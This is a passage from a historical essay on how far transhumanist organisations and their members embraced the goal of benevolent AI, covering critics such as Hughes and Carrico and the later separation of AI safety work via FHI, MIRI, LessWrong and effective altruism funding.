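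Effective accelerationists, who emerged on social media in 2022, are the most hostile to any slowdown. They want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, and some of them don't mind if machines eventually replace people. The investor Marc Andreessen, who sympathises with them, put the argument against delay in its harshest form in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". By the same standard, people who rushed out an AI that killed everyone would be guilty of murdering 8.2 billion people if a few more years of work would have made it safe.

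## How far transhumanist organisations took up the goal

Most people who argued in print about whether to hurry superintelligence or wait already thought it mattered more than almost anything else, so their arguments don't show how many other transhumanists agreed. An organisation can adopt an official text that few members care about, and members can hold a belief for years without acting on it. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, separated a movement's creeds from what its followers believe, and pointed out that most Christians cannot explain how their own denomination differs from others.

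### Declarations and FAQs

The oldest official text is the *Extropian Principles*, which More revised many times. The version of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reproduced, opens with "an unlimited lifespan" and "infinite existence". Version 2.6, from January 1996, lists artificial intelligence ninth among the technologies that More expected to speed up change, after virtual reality and large databases. He wrote that Extropians would "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and finally merge with them, which gave them less reason to ask whether the machines would be benevolent.

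That version mentions the Singularity in only one sentence, as something that was coming "in the eyes of some of us". The nearest thing to a safety policy is a promise of "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", followed in the same sentence by a promise that Extropians will not stifle progress.

In *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), posted to the mailing list on 21 October 1998, More said that a new version was nearly final. The list of technologies still included AI, but More had removed the sentence about the Singularity from the passage on accelerating progress. He argued for "a Surge, not a Singularity" that year, so he may have removed the sentence because he no longer liked the idea. Another possible reason is that he wanted the document to be less specific, since he had added a statement that it "deliberately does not specify particular beliefs, technologies,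 or conclusions". That approach leaves no room for a goal as specific as benevolent AI, whatever More thought of the goal.

The World Transhumanist Association's founders wrote their own declaration. In *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), a message of 8 April, Bostrom announced the version that would "have to do for now". The association, later renamed Humanity+, credits 22 authors, including Bostrom, More, Pearce and Leitl but not Yudkowsky.

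The *Transhumanist Declaration*, in the wording the association was using by 2002, says it would be tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies drove intelligent life to extinction. It does not mention AI as a possible cause, but its seventh article advocates the well-being of everything that has feelings, whether its mind is human, artificial, posthuman or animal. The article also appears in a French translation, *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002).

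The current text of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which the Humanity+ board adopted in March 2009, puts much more emphasis on risk than the earlier text. The third article warns of scenarios in which people lose "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". The fifth calls for reducing existential risks, preserving health, relieving grave suffering and improving human foresight to be urgent and heavily funded priorities.

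The Declaration still names AI only once, in the article on well-being, which now covers "any future artificial intellects". It therefore mentions AI as something that people might harm, but not as a danger to people. It also attributes the danger of new technologies "especially" to their misuse, whereas Yudkowsky mainly feared that well-meaning builders would make a mistake. Someone who counts AI among the existential risks can cite the fifth article to support their concern, but the article does not itself class AI as such a risk.

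The longer *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) comes closest to adopting the goal. One entry addresses the fear that posthumans or superintelligent machines might threaten ordinary people. Bostrom answered that whoever creates such a being has a duty to make sure it has humane inclinations, which amounts to the goal of benevolent AI, though he did not call it that. He also gave superintelligence and the Singularity an entry each, in a chapter that includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, cryonics and uploading. He reported that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others doubted that progress in AI would ever cause a very sudden change.

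It is less clear how far the FAQ entry shows that the wider movement shared the goal. Many others had commented on the FAQ, so it was more than Bostrom's private opinion, but he wrote it, and he published his paper on the paperclip maker in the same year. When he set out the movement's values under his own name, he made the opportunity to explore posthuman life the core value, with global security, technological progress and wide access as the conditions for it. He listed the development of machine intelligence further down, as one part of "getting smarter".

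Natasha Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983, last revised in 2020) hardly touches on the goal of benevolent AI. She calls ageing a disease and treats the enhancement of body and brain as essential.

### What members told the surveys

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members three times. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, dated the first survey to 2003 and the second to 2005, though he elsewhere gave 2004 for the first. More than 1,100 people answered these two surveys, a little over a third of the 3,000 members the association claimed, or fewer if some people answered both. About 45 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, much the same share as in the membership.

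One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. Hughes picked the ten with the most agreement in 2005.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People have a right to use technology to extend their capacities | 95% |
| Being open to new technology works better than banning it | 94% |
| Progress will come from human effort, not from divine intervention | 93% |
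| It would be good if people could become many times more intelligent | 92% |
| The meaning of life comes from human responsibility, not revelation | 86% |
| Women should have the right to end a pregnancy | 83% |
| The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including artificial intellects | 81% |
| It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years | 80% |
| I would consider uploading if it were the only way to stay conscious | 78% |
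| Parents should be able to use cloning once it is safe | 76% |

Anyone who agreed with five of the ten statements counted as a probable transhumanist, and 96 per cent of the transhumanists in the survey met that threshold. A person could meet it without having any opinion about AI. Only one statement mentions AI, and it concerns what people owe to machines, as in the Declaration. None of the statements concerns the Singularity or what machines might do to people.

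Hughes chose these statements because nearly everyone agreed with them, so the list would have left out a belief that was extremely important to a large minority. He also reported that nearly all transhumanists thought self-aware machines were possible, which is the premise of the argument for benevolent AI. However, nothing on the list shows that they considered the goal urgent.

The third survey, published in January 2008, did include a question about sudden change. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Jesse Reynolds, who worked for an American group that campaigns against some uses of human genetics, took this to mean that many members were promoting technologies they expected to do harm.

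The question can't support that reading, or many others. It combines four conditions, so anyone who expected an abrupt change in 2045 had to say no. "Cataclysmic" suggests disaster, but a member looking forward to the Singularity might have accepted the word because they agreed with the rest of the question. A member who expected AI to become dangerous slowly would have said no. Reynolds also emphasised that only 46 per cent thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, which he took to mean that most members foresaw serious conflict. Some of the other 54 per cent may have been undecided.

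#### Later surveys

More people expected a Singularity in a July 2012 survey funded by the Terasem Movement, which hopes to preserve people's minds in digital form. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported 818 responses in just over a week. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 per cent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity", 25.8 per cent chose slow progress and only 3.7 per cent chose extinction. Respondents who thought the Singularity would cause extinction had to choose between those two answers, so the survey may have undercounted pessimists.

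Brain enhancement was the respondents' most common ambition, at 85.1 per cent, followed by good health, radical life extension and immortality. Most also wanted to end war (68.9 per cent) and oppressive government (68.4 per cent). The published list extends to less popular ambitions such as colonising the Moon, abolishing money, cloning and ending gender, but includes none concerning AI. More than half of the respondents expected the Singularity, but the survey covered it as a prediction rather than an ambition.

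A year later the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) asked its audience directly about Singularitarianism. Hughes (2013) reports in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that almost half supported both it and transhumanism to some extent, about a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. Roughly one in three of the transhumanists surveyed was therefore indifferent or hostile to Singularitarianism.

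Hughes doubted that the supporters all meant the same thing by it. Only 52 per cent of them expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of everybody else. If 46 per cent of the audience supported Singularitarianism, the overall share expecting such a change was

0.46 × 52 + 0.54 × 31 ≈ 41 per cent

That is higher than the almost one-third in the association's third survey, but the question allowed ten more years and different people answered it, so the difference is not evidence that the belief had spread.

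Two smaller surveys add little to the evidence. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked "friends" when AI would surpass human intelligence, and about half of the 888 answers gave a date before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. He did not ask what anyone should do about such an AI. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2015) published a survey in which 66 of its 481 members took part. The announced questions covered religion, politics, the nature of God, consciousness and the problem of evil. Even if the 66 had been a random sample, a result near 50 per cent could easily have been wrong by 11 percentage points.

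#### Who answered

None of these samples was random. Pellissier thanked people who had shared the Terasem survey with thousands of their friends and followers on social media. Amara Angelica, who edited Kurzweil's news site, declined to link to the survey because she had doubts about privacy and the method. Nine in ten respondents were men, and more than half were under thirty.

A large number of answers doesn't cure this. Suppose that a share s of transhumanists expect the Singularity, and that they are twice as likely as the others to fill in a questionnaire about the future. The share among the answers will be

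2s ÷ (1 + s)

The survey could then show 56.5 per cent even if only 39 per cent of the movement expected the Singularity, whether 818 people answered or 80,000.

A bigger gap is that the published results don't show how many transhumanists wanted someone to work on making AI benevolent, or where they ranked this among their other hopes. The surveys do show that almost all transhumanists thought intelligent machines were possible, and that between a third and a little over half expected a dramatic break within their children's lifetimes. When asked what they wanted, they chose from other people's lists of longer lives and better brains.

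### What the organisations did

The activities of transhumanist organisations are even harder to measure. No one seems to have published figures on how many articles in *Extropy* or its successors dealt with AI, or on how much of the conference programmes did. The limited evidence that survives shows a movement with many interests.

At the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 conference in Chicago, Marvin Minsky proposed to solve overpopulation by uploading ten billion people to a computer of a few cubic metres. Philip Rosedale, the founder of the virtual world Second Life, asked how many of the audience had tried it, and about half raised their hands. These details come from a report by the journalist Ronald Bailey, which *The First Church of Transhumanism* (Muehlenberg, 2007) quotes mockingly. Minsky's talk is notable because he was a founder of AI research, but two speakers do not establish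 what the association's programme was.

The association also sponsored a conference on religion in Toronto in 2004. *Natasha Interviews Dr. James Hughes, PhD* (2006), an interview with Vita-More, describes plans for a "Campaign for a Future Friendly Culture". Members would write letters about films and books that were hostile to long life and human enhancement, and protest against or boycott the worst of them. Such a campaign suits people who think public disgust is the main obstacle to a posthuman future, whereas those who think the main obstacle is unfriendly AI would spend the effort elsewhere.

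*The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, eds, 2013), the movement's own anthology, gives a rough idea of how much attention AI received. It has a three-chapter part on the Singularity and a further chapter on general AI, but more of the book is about enhancing the body and mind. One of the Singularity chapters comes from the debate Hanson organised in 1998, so in 2013 the editors were still relying on fifteen-year-old material.

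For her doctoral thesis at York University in Toronto, *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists, as well as engineers, scientists and innovators whose work transhumanist ideas might have influenced. She defined transhumanists as people who take seriously radical life extension, posthumanity, and AI at or above the human level. She concluded that transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to campaign under one name, but that this flexibility also fragments the movement. Such interviews can be used to explain how one person comes to care about ageing and another about AI, but not to establish how many people care about each.

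Her finding helps explain why people who put benevolent AI first mostly built separate institutions, such as the Singularity Institute, which had its own conference, the Singularity Summit. A flexible movement could easily let them in, but it would have had difficulty adopting a goal that, in their view, made most of its other goals pointless for the time being.

### Hughes on waiting for the Kingdom

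Libertarians and AI researchers in the movement had their own objections to Friendly AI. James Hughes, who ran the IEET, objected to the state of mind he thought Friendly AI encouraged, though he accepted that rapid advances in AI, uploading and brain science were plausible and that people should prepare for them.

Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, complained that Singularitarians had adopted the structure of millennialism, the belief that a sudden event will soon end the present order and bring in a perfect one. He traced this to the Enlightenment, when thinkers turned the Christian expectation of a Kingdom of Heaven on Earth into a belief in inevitable human progress. He argued that science gives no reason to think any outcome is inevitable, and that people might destroy themselves or slip backwards.

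Hughes thought the belief did political damage. He argued that people who expect a superintelligence to solve every problem soon have no reason to make sacrifices now to reduce inequality or carbon emissions, just as they would have none if they expected the Kingdom of Heaven next week. He noticed that some Singularitarians applied this reasoning even to human enhancement. He also thought the idea appealed to libertarian businessmen because it gave them an excuse not to support any policy.

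In a chapter for Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Hughes made a second charge, against those who expected disaster unless the right people built the right machine. He called this the "messianic" form of Singularitarianism, in which a small, dedicated group would build a god to protect everyone else from a devil. He considered it magical thinking that left ordinary citizens with nothing to do but hope the group succeeded.

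More had made a similar point years before in the *Extropian Principles*, warning that faith in an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", makes people passive because it promises progress as a gift. Superintelligence would also fit this description, though More did not list it.

Yudkowsky's circle demanded activism of its members, so the charge of passivity fits their audience better than it fits them. In his early plans, Yudkowsky asked most people for money, programming or nothing. Coherent extrapolated volition would have given every human being an equal say in the result, but nobody outside the project would have had a say in whether to run it.

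Hughes's own survey also counts against a simple link between expecting the Singularity and giving up on politics. Among radical leftists, 58 per cent supported Singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everybody else. Hughes suggested that the revolutionary left had always liked the idea of a sudden break. That may be so, but revolutionaries are also among the people least willing to wait quietly for things to improve. In the Terasem survey, too, most respondents expected the Singularity, and 61 per cent still wanted to end social inequality. Wanting to end inequality does not mean campaigning against it, however, and nobody has measured whether people who expect the Singularity vote or protest less than others.

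Much depends on the speed of the change. If a hard takeoff is likely, it is sensible to care about it more than about tax rates, whether or not this is called millennialism. Hughes replied that people overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff because of their millennialist outlook, and that a build-up of smaller effects was far more likely and easier for democracies to control. That may be a good explanation if people did overestimate the chance, but somebody still has to show that they did, on grounds such as Hanson's.

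Hughes wanted technoprogressives to work on existing disputes over cyberwarfare, computer crime and dangerous technologies, which he thought would lay the groundwork for controlling AI. In 2013 he asked whether his allies were ready to support international police action against unsafe AI, like the action taken in Iraq over concern about other weapons. He also asked whether they would support off-switches for the Internet, which might stop a rogue AI but would also suit the Chinese censors. He left both questions open. Yudkowsky now in effect answers yes to the first, since he advocates a treaty with bombing as the last resort. Hughes had accused him of waiting for a machine to save the world, but on this issue Yudkowsky has turned to politics and supports harsher measures than Hughes was recommending.

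### Carrico and the displacement of democracy

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, attacked transhumanism for years on his blog, *Amor Mundi*. He called the movement's grandest hopes "superlative" and argued that superintelligence, endless life and unlimited abundance were old religious longings expressed in technical language. Talking about them, he thought, drew attention away from existing technologies and who controlled them.

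His criticism was mainly about politics rather than the forecasts. In Amor Mundi's *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), he argued that people's attitude to technological change tends to go with a political orientation, whatever they call themselves. Someone who sees the future as a problem for clever engineers will in practice side with rule by experts. The public then has no part in decisions about funding, regulation and who benefits, because those decisions look technical.

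Some people inside the movement shared part of this objection. The IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* quotes with approval a notice for a talk by the futurist Jamais Cascio, who wanted to set aside "algorithms and avatars" and discuss political power, social responsibility and human agency. The IEET added that new technologies do not arrive "fully-grown and pristine", and that companies and governments shape them through endless arguments over money and rules.

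That is a fair description of how AI has developed so far, and it is evidence against the early picture of a small team writing a seed AI in private. The problem of benevolence remains, though. If a democratically elected government orders an AI from its best engineers, they still need to know how to make it do what voters want.

Carrico rejected Hughes's distinction between sensible transhumanists and millennialist Singularitarians. In *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (Amor Mundi, 2009), he accused Hughes of crediting transhumanism with support for a guaranteed basic income. Carrico thought hardly any transhumanists wanted one and many would denounce it as "evil socialism". He attributed this to the number of market libertarians in the movement.

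The association's polls offer limited support for Carrico's claim about libertarians. Only 23 per cent of members in 2003 and 22 per cent in 2005 chose any libertarian label. Hughes counted 14 and 17 per cent as socialists, and the left as a whole came to just under 40 per cent. Carrico's claim fits the Extropians, who put their free-market principles in writing, better than the larger association that followed them. He was also partly right about the Singularity. Hughes's own figures show that almost half of the IEET's audience supported both creeds in 2013, so nobody could cleanly separate the two groups.

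Singularitarians responded angrily to Carrico. By his account, they accused him of "armchair psychoanalyzing" and name-calling, and one threatened him with a lawyer. In October 2007, a reader who signed himself "Utilitarian" replied more calmly in the comments under Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007). He set out Carrico's criticisms in ten points and accepted several. He agreed that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists, that some AI researchers had made extreme claims for years, and that enthusiasts for nanotechnology paid too little attention to politics. But he suspected that Carrico was partly complaining that others did not share his political preferences. Utilitarian gave great weight to Bostrom's argument about future generations, and he thought Carrico preferred to work on present problems. If so, the two men disagreed about values, and analysing other people's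 rhetoric would not settle that disagreement.

### Whether the resemblance to religion matters

Writers with different views have compared transhumanism to religion. Wesley J. Smith, an American lawyer who opposes transhumanism on conservative grounds, considers it a sad attempt to get the benefits of faith without God. Smith (2012) saw further evidence in an IEET poll in which 59.88 per cent of readers were atheists and 10.78 per cent agnostics. This is weak evidence, because most atheists are not transhumanists and a critic could also have cited a poll that found the readers devout.

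Some transhumanists don't consider the comparison with religion an insult. About a quarter of the World Transhumanist Association's members described themselves as religious or spiritual, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association incorporated in Utah in 2006. The futurist John Smart has welcomed the similarity between his idea of a global mind and the writings of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to unite with God at an "Omega Point".

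Singularity thought does resemble religion, with a coming event that divides history, a being of immense power, escape from the body, and the possibility of either bliss or destruction. "Utilitarian" did not deny this. He replied that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well, but only antibiotics work, and their motive doesn't show which one works. "Analysis of substance seems unavoidable," he wrote, and on substance he thought the case for advanced AI was far stronger than the case for any religious claim.

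This reply is correct as far as the truth of the belief goes. Singularitarians add that their Singularity would be a natural event, that people would have to cause it, and that it might go badly or never happen. Vinge also gave dates, so his prediction can be proved wrong. But failed dates have rarely ended a millennial movement, and Yudkowsky's movement continued after he missed his 2010 target for a seed AI.

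The resemblance matters to anyone who judges the idea by the number or fervour of its supporters. If a thrilling belief would attract just as many people whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence for it. Yudkowsky's later view, that AI will probably kill everyone, is less suspect in this respect than Kurzweil's, because few people find it consoling. Those who hold it may still find it flattering, since it implies that they are among the most important people who have ever lived.

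Another commenter, "jimf", thought "Utilitarian" was missing the point. However plausible the arguments looked, he wrote, nobody inside the movement was examining them impartially, because it was a cult. He quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader nobody can challenge and everybody considers infallible. "Utilitarian" answered by listing names including Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Minsky and Moravec, who he said criticised one another constantly. He could not find a single guru among them. By that definition, "Utilitarian" had the stronger case about the movement as a whole, since Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard had all attacked Yudkowsky's ideas in public. His answer applies less well to the narrower circle around the Singularity Institute, whose more excitable followers he agreed were too uncritical.

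"jimf" recalled that in 2004 a participant on the SL4 list had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody there seemed to find this strange. "jimf" put the chance that a lone amateur would build a dangerous AI over the holidays at "a fat zero". "Utilitarian" agreed about the amateur, but wanted research on the consequences of AI because companies and armies might one day build it, and he thought published work could make them more careful.

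In the exchange, "jimf" quoted a 1959 interview in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. To guard against it, Russell said that if a mistake would be "utterly disastrous", people should act only on what is probably true. His example was burning heretics. He said this might have been right if the theology behind it had been completely true, but the slightest chance of error made it wrong.

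"Utilitarian" objected that the rule would forbid nearly all public action. He argued that the chance of one person's efforts changing a policy is nearer to 0.00001 than to 0.51, as is the chance of one donation to malaria or cancer research making a difference. But Russell's rule covers only actions that would be disastrous if mistaken. A wasted donation is not a disaster, whether it goes to medical research or Friendly AI, so the rule gives no reason to withhold it. The rule is a much stronger objection to switching on a superintelligence in the belief that it will be kind.

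## How work on AI safety separated from transhumanism

In 2004 the Singularity Institute was a small charity whose staff, donors and readers had mostly met through transhumanist mailing lists. By 2024 universities, governments and large companies employed people to work on the safety of advanced AI, and many of these employees had no interest in cryonics or in becoming posthuman. The separation was gradual, and several veterans of the Extropians list worked on AI safety throughout.

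### Silicon Valley and the Summits

Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel had paid for the institute's first years. In 2005 it moved to Silicon Valley, where there were richer donors, and in 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000. Thiel already shared the older transhumanist hopes, and the same year he pledged up to $3.5 million for research on ageing.

Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also started the Singularity Summit in 2006, as a public conference for the institute. Half of the fourteen speakers at the first Summit, held at Stanford, came from transhumanist circles: Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil, More, Christine Peterson, John Smart and Yudkowsky. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. At the institute's last Summit, in October 2012, only three of the twenty speakers, Hanson, Kurzweil and Vinge, came from those circles. The others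 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

The 2010 Summit had the largest effect on AI. Two of the speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were starting DeepMind, a London company that meant to build general AI when few investors would consider the idea. Legg knew the scene well from working at Goertzel's company Webmind and writing to the SL4 list. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, and that Thiel's firm later invested £1.4 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investor. Sam Altman wrote the same year that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted AI stopped, but his remark about DeepMind matches the newspaper's account.

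In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Even so, the Singularity Institute had helped DeepMind, which was trying to build general AI straight away, although the institute wanted nobody to build a self-improving AI before solving the problem of Friendliness.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, along with its own name and web domain, to Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. By its own account, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the school. The following month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky's side kept the research but gave up the conference audience and the word "Singularity" to Kurzweil's.

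### A new audience

Yudkowsky had meanwhile found other readers through the blog Overcoming Bias. It began in November 2006 as part of the public outreach of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for long stretches, mostly about probability, self-deception and how to change one's mind. He hoped that people who reasoned better would also reason better about AI. In 2009 he and the institute launched LessWrong, where anyone could post, and his essays formed its core reading.

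The Extropians had told newcomers not to debate the basics, which included life extension and free markets. LessWrong's basics were rules of reasoning, which readers could accept without supporting life extension. From 2010 many readers came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. About a fifth of respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey said the novel had brought them there.

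They also did not all share Yudkowsky's main worry, unfriendly AI. When respondents to the same survey were asked what was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, about 14 per cent chose unfriendly AI and 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic. Transhumanist ideas were still common on LessWrong, where people earnestly discussed cryonics and plans such as Wei Dai's for breeding geniuses, but a reader could now come across the argument about AI without first joining a transhumanist group.

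### Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. The best history of the institute is by Anders Sandberg, who was on the Extropians list before working at FHI for most of its existence. He warns that his account is biased and incomplete.

The computer entrepreneur James Martin paid to start FHI, and the European Union funded its first major project, ENHANCE (2006–2008). FHI's part was to study the ethics of cognitive enhancement, a more academic name for intelligence amplification. For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", partly because outside professors sat on the institute's hiring panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers. Sandberg admits that some of this work mainly served to satisfy grants.

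By 2010 FHI was finishing its work on enhancement. Its members had concluded that enhancement would probably matter much less over the coming years than global catastrophes or AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Hassabis was one of the speakers, and an early draft of Bostrom's book was circulating at the time. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

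Drexler joined FHI in 2011, and Hanson was a research associate there. FHI brought several of the movement's best-known thinkers into a university without requiring them to change their views much. It also gave their ideas an audience of philosophers, civil servants and insurers. Its members later published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was a real science.

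In 2017 FHI set up a team to study how governments and companies should manage AI, and it became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the closure on "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy.

### Effective altruist money

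Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began organising it in 2009. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* describes its early emphasis on cheap ways to save lives, such as mosquito nets against malaria. Ord also worked at FHI. Sandberg recalls that effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from FHI, and that FHI in turn began choosing research topics according to where its work would make the most difference.

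The largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2012 their foundation, Good Ventures, teamed up with GiveWell, which ranks charities. The partnership produced Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a critique on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. He doubted its arguments and its competence. He suggested that people might build AI as a tool that answers questions, instead of an agent that pursues goals of its own. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of the risk, and by 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI one of its priorities. It gave the institute, by then called MIRI, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years.

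Sandberg's figures for FHI show how much this mattered.

| Source of FHI's money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford's Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
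| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's two grants came to about three and a half times the total from the other sources in the table. The limits on hiring left much of the larger grant unspent when FHI closed.

The grants came at least six years after FHI had turned to AI, so they can't have caused the turn. But they funded fellowships and salaries, so young people who had come to AI safety through charity, rather than through science fiction or the Singularity, could make a career of it.

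### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

Yudkowsky still used the term "Friendly AI" in 2011, in the title of his paper "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI". In November 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". At about the same time, MIRI also wrote in its research agenda of aligning superintelligence with human interests. "Alignment" soon became the usual term.

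The word "alignment" was easier to use in a grant application than "Friendly AI", and it applied to existing systems as well as future ones. A chatbot that flatters its users is slightly misaligned, but it would sound odd to call it unFriendly in Yudkowsky's sense. Researchers could therefore study alignment without believing in a hard takeoff, and test their ideas on machines they already had.

The change also narrowed the goal. A Friendly AI had to be good for people in general, whereas the definition of alignment that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2018 requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would meet that definition without being benevolent. Christiano knew this and treated the choice of what to want as a separate problem. Separating the two makes the technical work more manageable, but it also lets a company announce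 progress on alignment without saying whose wishes its AI will carry out. Coherent extrapolated volition had been an attempt to answer that question.

### Why it happened

One explanation is that the people worried about AI wanted academic respectability and dropped transhumanism because it embarrassed them. Some evidence supports this. When Muehlhauser published his history of the subject in 2012, a reader asked him to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because so many people dismissed the risk as science fiction. FHI's efforts to publish at AI conferences also fit this explanation.

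But a wish for respectability doesn't explain what people chose to work on, though it better explains how they wrote and the words they chose after 2014. In 2006 human enhancement was the more respectable topic, with European funding and journals that would print papers on it, yet FHI moved from enhancement to AI risk, which was then an embarrassing subject. The Singularity Institute also kept "Singularity" in its name until 2013, when it had just sold the name. If it had been seeking respectability, it would have dropped the word long before.

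The new audience explains more of the separation. As long as transhumanists supplied nearly all the donors and recruits, people working on AI safety had good reason to stay in the movement. LessWrong and effective altruism supplied other donors and recruits. To support AI safety work, an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities needs to accept only that AI might kill everybody and that someone could reduce the chance. Such a person would gain little from joining a society for people who hope to become posthuman.

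The aim had changed before either audience existed. The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to bring AI about sooner, and Yudkowsky gave up that aim between 2001 and 2003. FHI's members at Oxford also first saw AI mostly as a "potential radical amplifier of human capability", and only later became concerned mainly with its risks. Unlike reaching the Singularity, preventing a disaster can appeal to people who find the idea of posthumans repellent, so the change made it possible to cooperate with them.

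Even so, Yudkowsky's institute ran Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, years after he had changed his aim. That change allowed work on AI safety to separate from transhumanism, but the separation wasn't practical until the work gained new readers and donors. Without effective altruism, AI safety might well have remained one interest among many at transhumanist conferences.

The separation was also incomplete. FHI held a workshop on uploading in 2007, and many of the participants met again at another in 2023. In its last years, FHI started a programme on the moral status of digital minds. Yudkowsky wants to use a halt to AI to enhance human intelligence. People can now enter and leave the field of AI safety without encountering a transhumanist idea, but many of its founders still hold the views they held in the 1990s.

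### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that these movements belong together after all. Gebru is a computer scientist who had co-led Google's research on AI ethics, and Torres is a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

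They called the ideas behind it the "TESCREAL bundle", for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern revival, promoted by Goertzel and others, of a Russian tradition that hoped to conquer death and settle space. Rationalism means the community around LessWrong. The paper was meant to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

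Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres read what leading figures had written, followed journalists' reports on projects and money, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that the movements share roots and members, a belief that either paradise or doom is coming, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry.

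#### People and ideas in common

The claim about members is the strongest. Bostrom alone connects five of the seven. He contributed to the Extropians list, helped found the World Transhumanist Association, developed theories of superintelligence, influenced effective altruism and wrote the paper on astronomical waste from which much longtermist thinking starts. Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Hanson each connect several more. Thiel funded anti-ageing research, the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Many of the arguments behind effective altruism's interest in AI came from the Extropians.

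Jaiswal also reports their claim that a group of present and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen, has put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Charitable gifts alone could hardly reach that figure, so it would have to include pledges or investments in companies. New Humanist put Moskovitz and Tuna's donations through Open Philanthropy at over $1 billion, and much of their giving has gone to health in poor countries, which is unrelated to AGI.

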